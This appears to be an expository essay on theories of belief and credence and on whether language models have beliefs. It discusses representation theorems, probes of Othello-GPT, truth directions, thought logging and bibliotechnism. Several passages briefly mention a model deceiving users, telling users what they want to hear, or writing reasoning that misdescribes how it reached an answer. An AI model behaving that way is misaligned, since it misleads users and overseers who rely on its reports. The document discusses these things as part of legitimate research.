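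The argument is easier to assess with two monks, whom Elliott calls Zee and Zed. Suppose Zee has a credence of 0.6 in rain and Zed has a credence of 0.3. Both monks value all outcomes equally, so every act has the same expected utility for them, whatever their credences are. Neither prefers any act to another, so their preferences are identical even though their beliefs differ. If credences were defined by actual preferences, Zee and Zed would have to have the same credences.

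Many people respond that the monk is impossible, since he would surely prefer an end to suffering to a kick in the shins. Elliott thinks this doesn't help, because the same problem arises for people with ordinary preferences. If Mary had preferences only about whether to take her umbrella, every credence in rain above 0.5 would fit her original utilities equally well. The theorems that yield a single set of credences assume far more preferences than anyone has, including, in Savage's theorem, preferences among acts that no one could perform.

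Eriksson and Hájek rejected the proposals of de Finetti, Jeffrey, Ramsey, Lewis and Maher. They concluded that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive notion, which our best theory of rational belief and decision uses without defining it in other terms, much as geometry uses "point". A primitivist can still treat Mary's bets as evidence of her credences, but denies that her credences consist in the bets or in anything else we could describe without mentioning belief.

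Primitivism can account for the monk, but it supplies no test for deciding whether a thermostat or a chatbot has credences, since the theory that uses the notion is about agents who already have them. It also doesn't explain why one state is a credence of 0.6 and another a credence of 0.3, unless primitivists can find an explanation that doesn't rely on choice. Some philosophers look for one in comparisons of confidence, such as Mary's being more confident of rain than of snow, and try to recover the numbers from enough of these comparisons. Meacham and Weisberg prefer a modest position that is close to primitivism but leaves more to science. They would treat credence and utility as refinements of the everyday ideas of confidence and desire, and wait for psychologists to find out what these states are like and whether the notions are tenable.

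### Inaccurate or uninteresting

Meacham and Weisberg's own objection applies to people with plenty of preferences. Suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and then exchanges his credences and utilities for Professor Moriarty's but keeps his preferences. The theorem still yields the credences that Holmes has given up. A committed defender will reply that the exchange is impossible, because Holmes's preferences determine his credences. But that is a substantial claim about minds that isn't part of the theorem. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the defender must offer it as either a discovery about people or a stipulation about words, and that neither version succeeds.

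The view conflicts with what people do if it is meant as a discovery about them. Some drivers go three miles out of their way for petrol that is ten cents a gallon cheaper, and spend more on the extra driving than they save. Many shoppers will cross town to pay $40 for groceries instead of $50, but not to pay $2,285 for a computer instead of $2,295. We could make such choices fit the view by counting every passing impulse and habit, such as a love of grocery bargains, as part of someone's utilities. But then "utility" would just mean whatever remains of a preference after we subtract belief, and nobody could fail to maximise it. In experiments, people also reliably violate the axioms that the theorems need.

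A defender might claim instead that people approximately maximise expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg answer that rival theories, such as later versions of prospect theory, approximate people better at the same level of detail. All that remains of the claim is that people tend to stake more on what they believe more firmly, and we knew that without a theorem. A defender might also claim only that the theorem would describe our minds correctly if our preferences satisfied the axioms. But we have no evidence about people whose preferences do. Meacham and Weisberg compare this to claiming that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires, when they might instead have such desires and the willpower to override them.

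If the definition is a stipulation, no experiment can refute it. But then most of us have no credences in the stipulated sense, because our preferences violate the axioms, and it is hard to see why we should care about a state that most of us are never in. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap allowed theorists to replace a vague concept with a precise one, provided that the new concept applies to most of the same cases, and the stipulated concept doesn't. The stipulation would also make decision theory useless as advice, because anyone who had credences and utilities in the stipulated sense would already be maximising expected utility.

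This is convincing against the exact definition, but it does less damage to the idea that a state is a credence mainly because of its connection with choice. Elliott points out that most rivals to expected utility theory add to it, for example by allowing for attitudes to risk, and still make a bet more valuable the more confident the bettor is. These additions do affect the measured credences, though. Suppose people who are 60 percent confident of rain bet as an expected utility maximiser would if she were only 50 percent confident. Ramsey's procedure would record a credence of 0.5, and the interpreter could correct it only by learning how confidence actually affects people's choices.

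### The same choices from a different belief function

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, raised a problem that would remain even if everyone's preferences satisfied every axiom. He showed that the same agent can also be described as having degrees of belief that are not probabilities. His second description multiplies her probability for each proposition by 9 and adds 1, so what she is certain of gets 10 and what she rules out gets 1. Mary's 0.6 in rain becomes 6.4, and her 0.4 in dry weather becomes 4.6. These add up to 11, but she is certain that one or the other will happen, and certainty is 10. The new numbers therefore break the addition law even if we allow for the longer scale.

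If Mary used these degrees of belief to calculate expected utility in the usual way, her choices could change, so Zynda changed the rule as well. For each possible outcome of an act, the new rule multiplies the utility by the degree of belief and subtracts the utility, then adds up the results. Taking the umbrella scores (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45, and leaving it scores (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36. These are nine times the old values of 5 and 4. Every act's value is multiplied by nine in the same way, so both descriptions predict the same preferences, and none of Mary's choices could be evidence for one over the other.

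Savage proved that only one probability function fits an agent's preferences if the agent maximises expected utility. Zynda's argument is compatible with this result, since he claims only that the preferences do not establish that the agent maximises expected utility. A defender of the standard description therefore needs another reason to prefer it, such as its simplicity. Anyone who infers a language model's probabilities from its choices also has to assume a rule for combining belief with value.

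Zynda's two descriptions of Mary may not disagree. They could be two scales for one quantity, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Both put her confidence in rain 60 percent of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top. The addition law also carries over to the non-probability scale, where one adds the numbers for two incompatible propositions and then subtracts 1. In a draft, *realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott asks when such alternatives are different psychological theories and when they differ only in notation. If these two differ only in notation, then "Mary's beliefs are probabilities" means only that her confidence has a structure which probabilities can represent conveniently.

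A more drastic change of scale shows why the question is hard. If we square Mary's probabilities and have the decision rule take square roots before it does anything else, her choices stay the same, but the numbers for rain and dry weather change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.36 and 0.16. She is 1.5 times as confident of rain as of dry weather on the ordinary scale, and 2.25 times as confident on the new one. Someone who thinks that such ratios are real features of Mary's mind has to say which is correct, and we can't tell from her choices unless we already know what rule she uses to make them.

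### Holding beliefs fixed and changing desires

Elliott accepts that the monk example refutes any view on which actual preferences always settle credences. He defends a form of functionalism that also counts the preferences a person would have under other conditions. Lewis had already considered what people would do after receiving different evidence, but this doesn't distinguish Zee from Zed, because no forecast would make a monk care about getting wet. Elliott therefore asks what they would prefer if their beliefs stayed the same and their desires changed. If both had Mary's original utilities, Zee would take the umbrella, which would be worth 5 to him against 4 for leaving it, while Zed would leave it, because that would be worth 7. For any two different sets of credences, some set of desires would lead to different preferences, as long as the right decision theory resembles expected utility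 theory and places no severe limits on desire.

Elliott imagines a transparent robot called Robo with two compartments in its head, one for beliefs and one for desires. Engineers can see what state each compartment is in but do not at first know what the states mean. Different pairs of states often lead to the same behaviour, so the engineers cannot infer Robo's beliefs from what it does. Instead, for each state of the belief compartment, they work out the patterns of preference it would produce with every possible state of the desire compartment. Only one set of credences matches that whole collection of patterns. The engineers could therefore tell what Robo believes even if it were as indifferent as the monk.

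This is a good answer to the monk, but it depends on how Robo is built. Its designers made it follow a decision theory exactly and gave it a belief state that stays the same when its desires change. Elliott admits that human brains are messier, and requires only that the states of a typical, well-functioning person fit the theory closely enough. Like Lewis, he then ascribes credences to an unusual individual according to what her states do in typical people. The reply to Zynda is weaker. The engineers know which decision theory Robo follows because its designers told them. Without that information, they could assign either of Zynda's sets of numbers to the same states.

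The philosopher David Christensen objected that beliefs have many effects besides guiding choices. Someone may make a good impression because she is confident that people will like her, and an athlete may perform badly because he expects to fail. Defining beliefs by their effect on choices alone therefore looks arbitrary. Elliott agrees that the other effects count, but gives them less weight. In his toy example, a belief state has three roles with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a state qualifies as that belief state if the weights of the roles it fills add up to at least 4. It must fill the most important role, since the other two add up to only 3, and at least one of the others.

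He gives the connection with preferences the most weight, partly because of examples. A child who has every reason to think there is no werewolf in the closet, but acts as if there were one, seems to believe in the werewolf. The example is not decisive, because the child may be acting out of fear without believing in werewolves. Meacham and Weisberg mention a similar case, in which people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off a desk.

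Elliott's better argument is that a theory of credence should explain why it makes sense to call one person twice as confident as another, and that nothing explains this as well as the part confidence plays in choices between gambles. If he is right, we do learn something about what credence is from Ramsey's procedure. But the resulting account identifies credences with inner states that have the right effects on choice, so it no longer defines them by choices alone. Whether people, let alone chatbots, contain states that stay the same while their desires change depends on how they are built.

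## The view that beliefs are internal states

The engineers in Elliott's example could read Robo's credences because its head had a compartment for them. Representationalists think every believer must have something similar. They hold that a belief is an internal state that carries content and plays a certain causal role. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske developed the best-known versions of this view, from which Goldstein and Levinstein draw three requirements in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). If Mary believes that it is raining, some state of her brain must carry information about rain, help cause what she does, and combine with her other states roughly as beliefs combine in ordinary reasoning.

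### Why behavioural fit is not enough

Interpretationists can accept that Mary has such a state, but they deny that she needs one in order to believe. Representationalists reply that beliefs are supposed to explain behaviour, as when we say that Mary took the umbrella because she believed it would rain. If her belief were only a pattern in what she does and would do, taking the umbrella would be part of that pattern, and it is hard to see how a pattern could cause one of its own parts. Lewis avoided this difficulty by making beliefs inner causes, but he held that overall fit determines which inner states they are.

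The view also appeals to the role of beliefs in inference. Suppose Mary hears the forecast, takes her umbrella, calls off a picnic and brings in the washing. If a single state representing rain causes all three acts, it explains why they go together and why a corrected forecast would reverse them all. If each act came from a separate habit, interpreting Mary as believing that it will rain might still fit her behaviour, but only by luck. In the extreme case of a machine that looks up every response in a giant table, such an interpretation could fit perfectly even though nothing inside the machine represents rain.

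Representationalists then have to say what makes a state stand for rain. Dretske held that a state carries the information that p when, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of p is 1. Others require only that the state makes p more probable. Neither condition is enough, because a belief can be false. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the standard example, in which flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent flies or bees, and the frog could never be mistaken. Most theories therefore appeal to function. The state represents flies if evolution or learning selected it for its role in dealing with flies, so the frog makes an error when a bee triggers it. In a language model, training selects the states. Training to predict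 the next word may select only for states that track text, but some philosophers argue that later training, in which people reward factually accurate answers, selects for states that track the world.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add a practical reason for looking inside language models. Economists can get people to reveal their credences by paying them for good forecasts. Under one scheme, someone who announces a credence of x in rain receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If Mary's real credence is 0.6, she can expect 76 cents from announcing 0.6 but only 67 cents from announcing 0.9, and she can expect the most from announcing her real credence. A language model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear that it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein's claim that these models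 do not plan over long periods is out of date. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a task into parts, write and test the code, and change course when a plan fails. But researchers still have far better access to a network than to a brain. They can record every number in it, change any of them, and rerun it from the same starting point.

### Probes, interventions and a board game

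A network's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. A probe is a second, much smaller program that predicts some fact from those numbers. A researcher feeds the network many inputs for which she knows the fact, trains the probe on part of the resulting activity and tests it on the rest. The probe never receives the inputs themselves, so if it predicts well, the activity must carry information about the fact. The simplest probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a fixed weight and add the results. Nonlinear probes can detect more complicated relationships, but they may also compute more of the answer themselves.

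The best-known use of the method is an experiment with the board game Othello. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million transcripts of legal but otherwise random games. Each transcript listed only the squares played, represented by 60 arbitrary symbols, so the network had to learn from the transcripts that there was a board and that C4 is next to B4. The trained network, Othello-GPT, made an illegal move its top prediction only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorisation could not explain this accuracy, because when the researchers removed every game that opened on C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained the network on the rest, its error rate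 was still only 0.02 percent.

A list of past moves does not directly show which moves are legal now, because one move can turn over many discs. Li and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. At the best layer, nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for probes of an untrained network. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20 percent.

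Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate this view with a thought experiment. You are playing Othello, and something that has only heard the moves starts calling out next moves, nearly all of them legal. You look and find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board exactly. You would naturally conclude that the caller has been keeping track of the game and choosing its calls accordingly.

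A probe might recover the board from Othello-GPT's activity even if the network doesn't use a representation of the board to predict moves. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the network might store only the list of moves. A sufficiently powerful probe could recover that list, learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board. To rule this out, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity partway through a game and observed its predictions. They kept the list of moves the same, chose one square and adjusted the activity until the probe gave a different result for that square. They had to repeat the adjustment at several successive layers because the network otherwise tended to restore the original disc.

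After the intervention, Othello-GPT's predictions fit the altered position, as they should if it used its internal board. The researchers compared its leading predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 2.68 without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is especially good evidence because those positions could not have appeared in training.

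Linear probes had failed because the researchers had trained them on the wrong categories. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT encodes a disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A black disc therefore changes category with every move. With these categories, linear probes could read the board, and simple linear changes to the model's internal activity altered its predicted moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they had learned very similar features of the board. After training on all the random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, about 3 to 6 percent of the results contained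 an error.

Later research suggests, according to Millière and Buckner, that Othello-GPT works out its internal board from many local rules that sometimes conflict, not by one consistent method. This finding concerns how the network arrives at the board, so it does not undermine the evidence that the network uses it. However, there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves to compare them. Its internal state carries information and affects what it does, which meets two of the three requirements, but the evidence that it reasons with that state is much weaker.

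### Four standards for a belief-like state

The Othello researchers knew what was on every square, but nobody has a complete list of everything a chatbot might have beliefs about. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking for a more general internal feature that separates the claims a model treats as true from those it treats as false, and perhaps also reflects its degree of confidence. They propose four standards for deciding whether such a feature is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A feature can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

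To test accuracy, a researcher uses settled facts that the model should know, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The candidate state fails if a probe of it does little better than guessing. This standard is related to charity, but Lewis required only that Karl's beliefs be reasonable given his evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that reasonableness may be the better requirement in theory, since someone could train a model on falsehoods. They prefer accuracy because it is easier to check and because true beliefs would help explain why a model performs well. But most settled facts are also easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them, so a state that tracked either property would pass the test too.

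Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement draws on the Bayesian ideal. If the internal state comes in degrees, they require those degrees to obey the probability axioms, at least approximately, and to cover logical combinations of claims. Suppose a probe yields 0.6 for "It will rain in Bergen tomorrow". It should yield 0.4 for the negation, about 0.6 for any paraphrase, and no more than 0.6 for "It will rain in Bergen tomorrow and the ferry will sail". If it yields 0.7 for the negation, the state fails the requirement, and a researcher can tell this without knowing whether it will rain.

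Lewis's interpreter used the axioms to decide which credences to ascribe to Karl, but here the researcher first obtains numbers from the machine and then uses the axioms to check whether they behave like credences. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a representation which helps to explain a model's success should come close to our best account of rational belief, and that we could not say what a model believed if its confidence changed whenever we rephrased the question. They do not require conditionalisation, because they think that philosophers agree less about how beliefs should change than about how they should fit together at one time, and that methods for tracking a model's beliefs over time are still immature.

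Coherence alone cannot identify beliefs. For any possible world, assigning 1 to every claim that is true there and 0 to every claim that is false satisfies the probability axioms, even if Paris is in Spain in that world. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues built a probe that searched for coherence without labelled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein found its results fragile, which they attribute to the many things besides belief that are also coherent.

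Uniformity requires one method of reading the state to work for every topic. A researcher might train a probe on sentences about cities and then test it on sentences about plants. The state fails the requirement if each topic needs a new probe. A probe that works across topics can be used where we do not already know the answers, such as to find out what a model thinks about a disputed question. But Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic standard, and it is hard to see it as part of what belief is. A creature whose brain stored beliefs about plants and cities in different ways would still have both sorts of belief, although a neuroscientist would have more trouble reading them.

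Use, the standard closest to Fodor's idea of a belief, requires the model to rely on the state in producing its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. A researcher shifts the activity that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. If its advice stays the same, the state fails the test. However, beliefs affect behaviour only in combination with goals. A model that wanted to deceive us would also need true beliefs, but would use them to produce different answers.

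### How probes for truth have fared

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that their probes could distinguish true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Their test sentences included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on their negations. Such probes may have learned to detect something like a simple positive sentence from Wikipedia.

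*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a later finding by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that suggests how this could happen. Language models seem to encode truth along two directions in their activity, a general one and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Suppose, for simplicity, that the general component is +1 for every true sentence and −1 for every false one, and that the other component is the same for affirmative sentences but has the opposite sign for negated ones. Because the two components are identical for affirmative sentences, a probe trained only on those might give the second twice as much weight as the first. It would then score the true sentence "Penguins cannot fly" at 1 − 2 = −1 and classify it as false. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can learn to rely on the general component, which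 Bürger and colleagues found also works for new topics.

There is better evidence now than in 2023 that models use these internal states. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and found that altering the activity that seemed to encode the answer changed how the model classified the statements. They also found that sufficiently large models have a clear linear structure for truth that carries over between different sets of statements, although the direction sometimes differed between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Their intervention is good evidence that a model relies on the state when asked to judge truth, but weaker evidence that the same state guides other behavior, such as giving advice about umbrellas.

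In a May 2026 draft, Friedman and Duede cite work from 2025 that overcomes some of the earlier failures, but they find no consensus on whether these models have beliefs. Researchers have also developed methods that do not require a separate probe for each fact. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two of them, activation oracles and circuit tracing. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another network's activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. It can answer questions that nobody anticipated, but because it is a capable language model, researchers still have to check whether its answers come from the activity or from its own reasoning. Circuit tracing follows the steps from an input to an output. Researchers using it found that a model composing a poem had activated possible rhyming words before it wrote the line that led to them.

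### Chalmers's log of thoughts

Even with a perfect truth probe, we would learn only which claims a model treats as true. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the more ambitious programme of explaining AI systems by identifying their attitudes towards propositions, including beliefs, credences and goals. Finding the active concepts in a network is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" might both be active whether the system represents killing humans or not killing them. Identifying the proposition is not enough either, because a system may believe that banks often refuse loans to a certain group, or it may have that as a goal.

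Chalmers calls the central challenge "thought logging". A separate program would use the facts about a system's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, to produce a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. This is Lewis's problem of interpreting Karl, with computational facts in place of physical ones. We can know nearly all such facts about an AI system. A complete log would still be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements or the most significant attitudes.

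Current methods cover only parts of this. Probes need examples with known answers, and they apply more naturally to beliefs than to goals. Using another method, researchers changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and it began advising visitors to fly to Rome. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", so the change had not given the model a proper belief about where the tower is. A third method breaks a model's activity down into many separate features. It found one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening that feature made a chatbot talk about the bridge obsessively. But the feature corresponds to a concept, not to a claim that could be believed. Some models write out their reasoning in sentences, but these can omit or misdescribe the processes that produced their answers.

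Chalmers avoids some disputes about whether machines have minds by allowing for generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has representations and goals in this sense. This makes it easier to start logging a machine's attitudes, but a successful log would not settle whether a chatbot believes things in the sense that a person does. Chalmers treats that as a further question, and thinks the disagreement is partly about which of several notions should be called "belief".

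### Does the search need behaviour first?

Friedman and Duede think that these methods are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers begin with behaviour. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. Suppose Mary is planning a wedding and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of rain. She might accept that it will rain and hire a tent, although she would bet on a dry day. Her acceptance guides her plans and has to fit with her other plans, so it could meet much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief. We can tell belief from acceptance only by seeing what happens in other situations. Belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when the stakes change, while acceptance depends on the stakes.

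The same problem arises if a person's beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations draw out different ones. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences is too crude to detect such differences. It may also reflect the researcher's categories, as the early Othello probes did when they looked for black and white pieces. Friedman and Duede recommend studying what models do across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts, tools and histories, before interpreting anything inside them. For example, researchers have found that when models make things up, their answers tend to read more like stories. We can use this as a warning sign without any theory of what the models believe.

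The argument comes from a dispute in neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by generating a weak electric field, and they change their signals when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. Observations of fish hunting then showed that whole-body signals mainly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that affect a much smaller area of the body. When the researchers applied these localized signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

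A representationalist can accept the lesson of this example, because the observations led to a discovery about what was inside the fish. Similarly, the case of acceptance shows that researchers may not be able to use a probe to identify which state is a belief, but a belief may still be an internal state. Researchers could also run Friedman and Duede's test while recording a network's activity, first changing the evidence for rain while keeping the stakes fixed, then changing the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed. A state that changed with the evidence but not with the stakes would be a better candidate for belief than one that did the reverse. Friedman and Duede consider designing suitable data a research problem in its own right, but they do not claim that it is insoluble, and they agree that work on internal mechanisms is worth pursuing.

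Behaviour can be ambiguous too. If a chatbot gives conflicting answers to the same question in different conversations, it may have no stable belief, or it may have one and sometimes tell users what they want to hear. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the second possibility. The answers alone might not show which is true, but a probe that found the same internal state behind all of them would be evidence of a stable belief. Partly for this reason, Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to find it easier than interpretationists do to decide whether language models have beliefs.

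But representationalists cannot ignore behaviour, because they define belief partly by its causal role. If a state affects a model's answers when a question is worded one way but not when it is worded another way, it may not be a belief by Fodor's standard, however accurately a probe can read it. Researchers can find this out only by testing what the model does in many situations.

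## Positions on whether language models have beliefs

Philosophers have reached opposite conclusions about whether chatbots believe anything, though few of them disagree about what chatbots can do. They disagree about what belief requires beyond those abilities, and sometimes about whether words like "answer" and "tell" accurately describe a chatbot's behaviour.

### From answering questions to having beliefs

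The philosophers of language Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the most generous position, holding in a 2025 book that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe, want and plan. Most writers on the minds of language models defend or deny one capacity at a time. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats Cappelen and Dever as an exception because they defend many at once, although they take no position on consciousness.

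Their argument starts from the everyday observation that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows something about that topic, and that knowing something involves believing it. Answering is also an action, actions have intentions, and an intention involves a goal. We reason about other people in this way all the time. A teacher who sets an exam, for example, assumes that correct answers indicate knowledge.

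Cappelen and Dever treat a language model's answers as evidence that it has beliefs, but they don't claim that believing consists in giving such answers. They therefore don't count thought experiments in which a mindless machine gives all the right replies as objections. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we suspect him, even though an innocent person could be standing there. Goldstein and Levinstein contrast this approach with their own, which takes existing theories of belief and checks whether language models meet the conditions those theories set. Cappelen and Dever think we should not start from a theory, since nobody needed one to find out that other people have minds.

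A critic can object that the word "answer" is ambiguous. A railway timetable answers the question of when the next train leaves, but it doesn't know anything. If a chatbot answers questions only in that sense, we can't infer that it has knowledge. If it answers them as a clerk at an information desk does, we can infer knowledge, but then the supposedly simple observation that it answers questions presupposes that it has a mind. Cappelen and Dever reply that anyone who accepts the answers but denies the knowledge can't explain why the chatbot is reliable, and has no reason to ask it about Spain after it correctly answers a question about France.

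That is a fair reply to the timetable comparison, because nobody compiled a list of the chatbot's answers in advance. But the exam comparison is less helpful than it looks. An exam shows what students know only because the teacher has some idea of how students usually reach correct answers. She would ignore the marks of anyone who had seen the answer key, and a chatbot that had only memorised its training text would be like that student. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do more than memorise. One of their examples is a network trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2. At first it solved every training problem but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had developed a general method that also worked on the new problems. This is good evidence against the claim that such models only ever memorise, but it comes from studying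 how a network learns, which Cappelen and Dever hoped to avoid.

### New names for new things

The people who wrote a chatbot's training text may deserve the credit for its good answers. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea into what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

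Lederman and Mahowald show that chatbots could produce sentences nobody has written before and still only be passing on meaning from human text. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare, because a causal chain connects it to the name the biographer wrote. They call this derivative meaning. A program that picks single words at random from its training text might happen to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Each word would have a meaning, but the sentence would be an accident, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence.

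A simple program can take a real sentence and replace one name with another. It might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, even if no one has ever thought it, because the program preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models are sensitive to whether a reader could understand their training text, a more demanding feature than sentence structure. If so, even long passages of new text can inherit their meaning from human writers.

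New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Suppose a chatbot writes a small program, calls it Tidewright, and later warns the user that Tidewright has a bug. Nobody had used the name for that program before, so it can't have inherited its reference from the training text. If the chatbot intended to name the program, as a human programmer would, that intention would explain the reference. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem and consider it a serious challenge to bibliotechnism.

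Lederman and Mahowald argue only that if interpretationism is true, language models' naming of new things is evidence that they have beliefs, because beliefs and intentions would explain it well. A good explanation must be simple and must accurately predict what would happen in other circumstances. Lederman and Mahowald compare a falling apple with a person buying coffee. A desire to reach the ground explains the apple's fall about as simply as gravity does, but it probably predicts less accurately what the apple would do in other conditions. Explaining the purchase in terms of the buyer's cells would be far more complicated than saying "she wanted coffee", without enough extra accuracy to make up for it. A language model's naming of something new, such as Tidewright, seems closer to the coffee case, since the alternative explanation is a calculation over billions of numbers. But this conclusion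 is more modest than Cappelen and Dever's, because interpretationism allows even very simple creatures to have beliefs.

A bibliotechnist could reply that the user gives "Tidewright" its reference by reading the name and accepting it. This reply is less plausible when a coding agent names a file and opens it by that name fifty steps later, before anyone has seen the name. The bibliotechnist would then have to say that the name is only a label inside a machine and refers to nothing until a person reads it.

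### Bargaining games and unstable plans

Goldstein and Levinstein think it is too early to say whether language models have beliefs. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world internally, partly from probes of models such as Othello-GPT. But on nearly every theory, beliefs must also combine with desires to produce action, and they think the evidence is inconclusive on whether language models have stable dispositions to act.

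On one view, mostly producing text does not disqualify a chatbot from having beliefs. A person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires, and some language models already control robots. A Google robot controlled by a language model could pick out a bag of crisps from other objects on a counter when asked.

Goldstein and Levinstein cite, as evidence of strategy, a 2024 study in which Mei and colleagues had chatbots play bargaining games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more after it had played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers didn't change, but it tended to ask for less as the responder after it had played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take such adjustments to suggest that the models can use game theory to deal with other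 agents.

Perhaps a chatbot that has played the responder works out what a responder will accept. A more mundane explanation is that, if the earlier round is still in the conversation, its text about sharing money may make generous text more likely to follow. The two models also adjusted in different roles, which makes the adjustments harder to explain. If a chatbot has a strategy, changes of wording that don't affect the game shouldn't alter it, and Goldstein and Levinstein recommend testing for this.

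Coding agents provide better evidence because they carry out longer plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein see three complications: users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of the last, and training leaves a mix of tendencies with no clear order of priority. The point about users is weak, since an employee whose boss tells her to fix a bug can want to fix it. A lack of lasting memory doesn't rule out belief either, because someone who forgets everything overnight can still believe in the afternoon that it is raining. The mix of tendencies is a bigger problem, because if several sets of instructions and habits compete to control the agent, there may be no single set of desires for an interpreter to find.

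The most serious threat, in their view, is that a small change in a prompt can lead to very different behaviour. One possible response is to treat each conversation as a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. This would explain why a chatbot can be competent within a conversation but inconsistent across conversations, but its beliefs and desires would last only as long as the conversation.

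### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. He defines quasi-desires in the same way. These terms let a programmer ask whether a coding agent quasi-believes it is running on Linux or Windows without first settling what thinking is.

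Interpretationists define belief in terms of behaviour of the right kind. Chalmers uses their definition for what he calls "quasi-belief", but doesn't claim that it captures belief, since most philosophers doubt that such behaviour is enough. An interpretationist can say that quasi-beliefs are beliefs, while a representationalist can ask whether a suitable internal state lies behind them. Both can agree that an agent quasi-believes it is running on Linux and will probably use Linux commands.

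Whether a chatbot has a quasi-belief depends on how consistently it behaves. One that said different things about Linux every time someone rephrased the question might have no quasi-belief on the matter. Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, with gaps where their behaviour is erratic.

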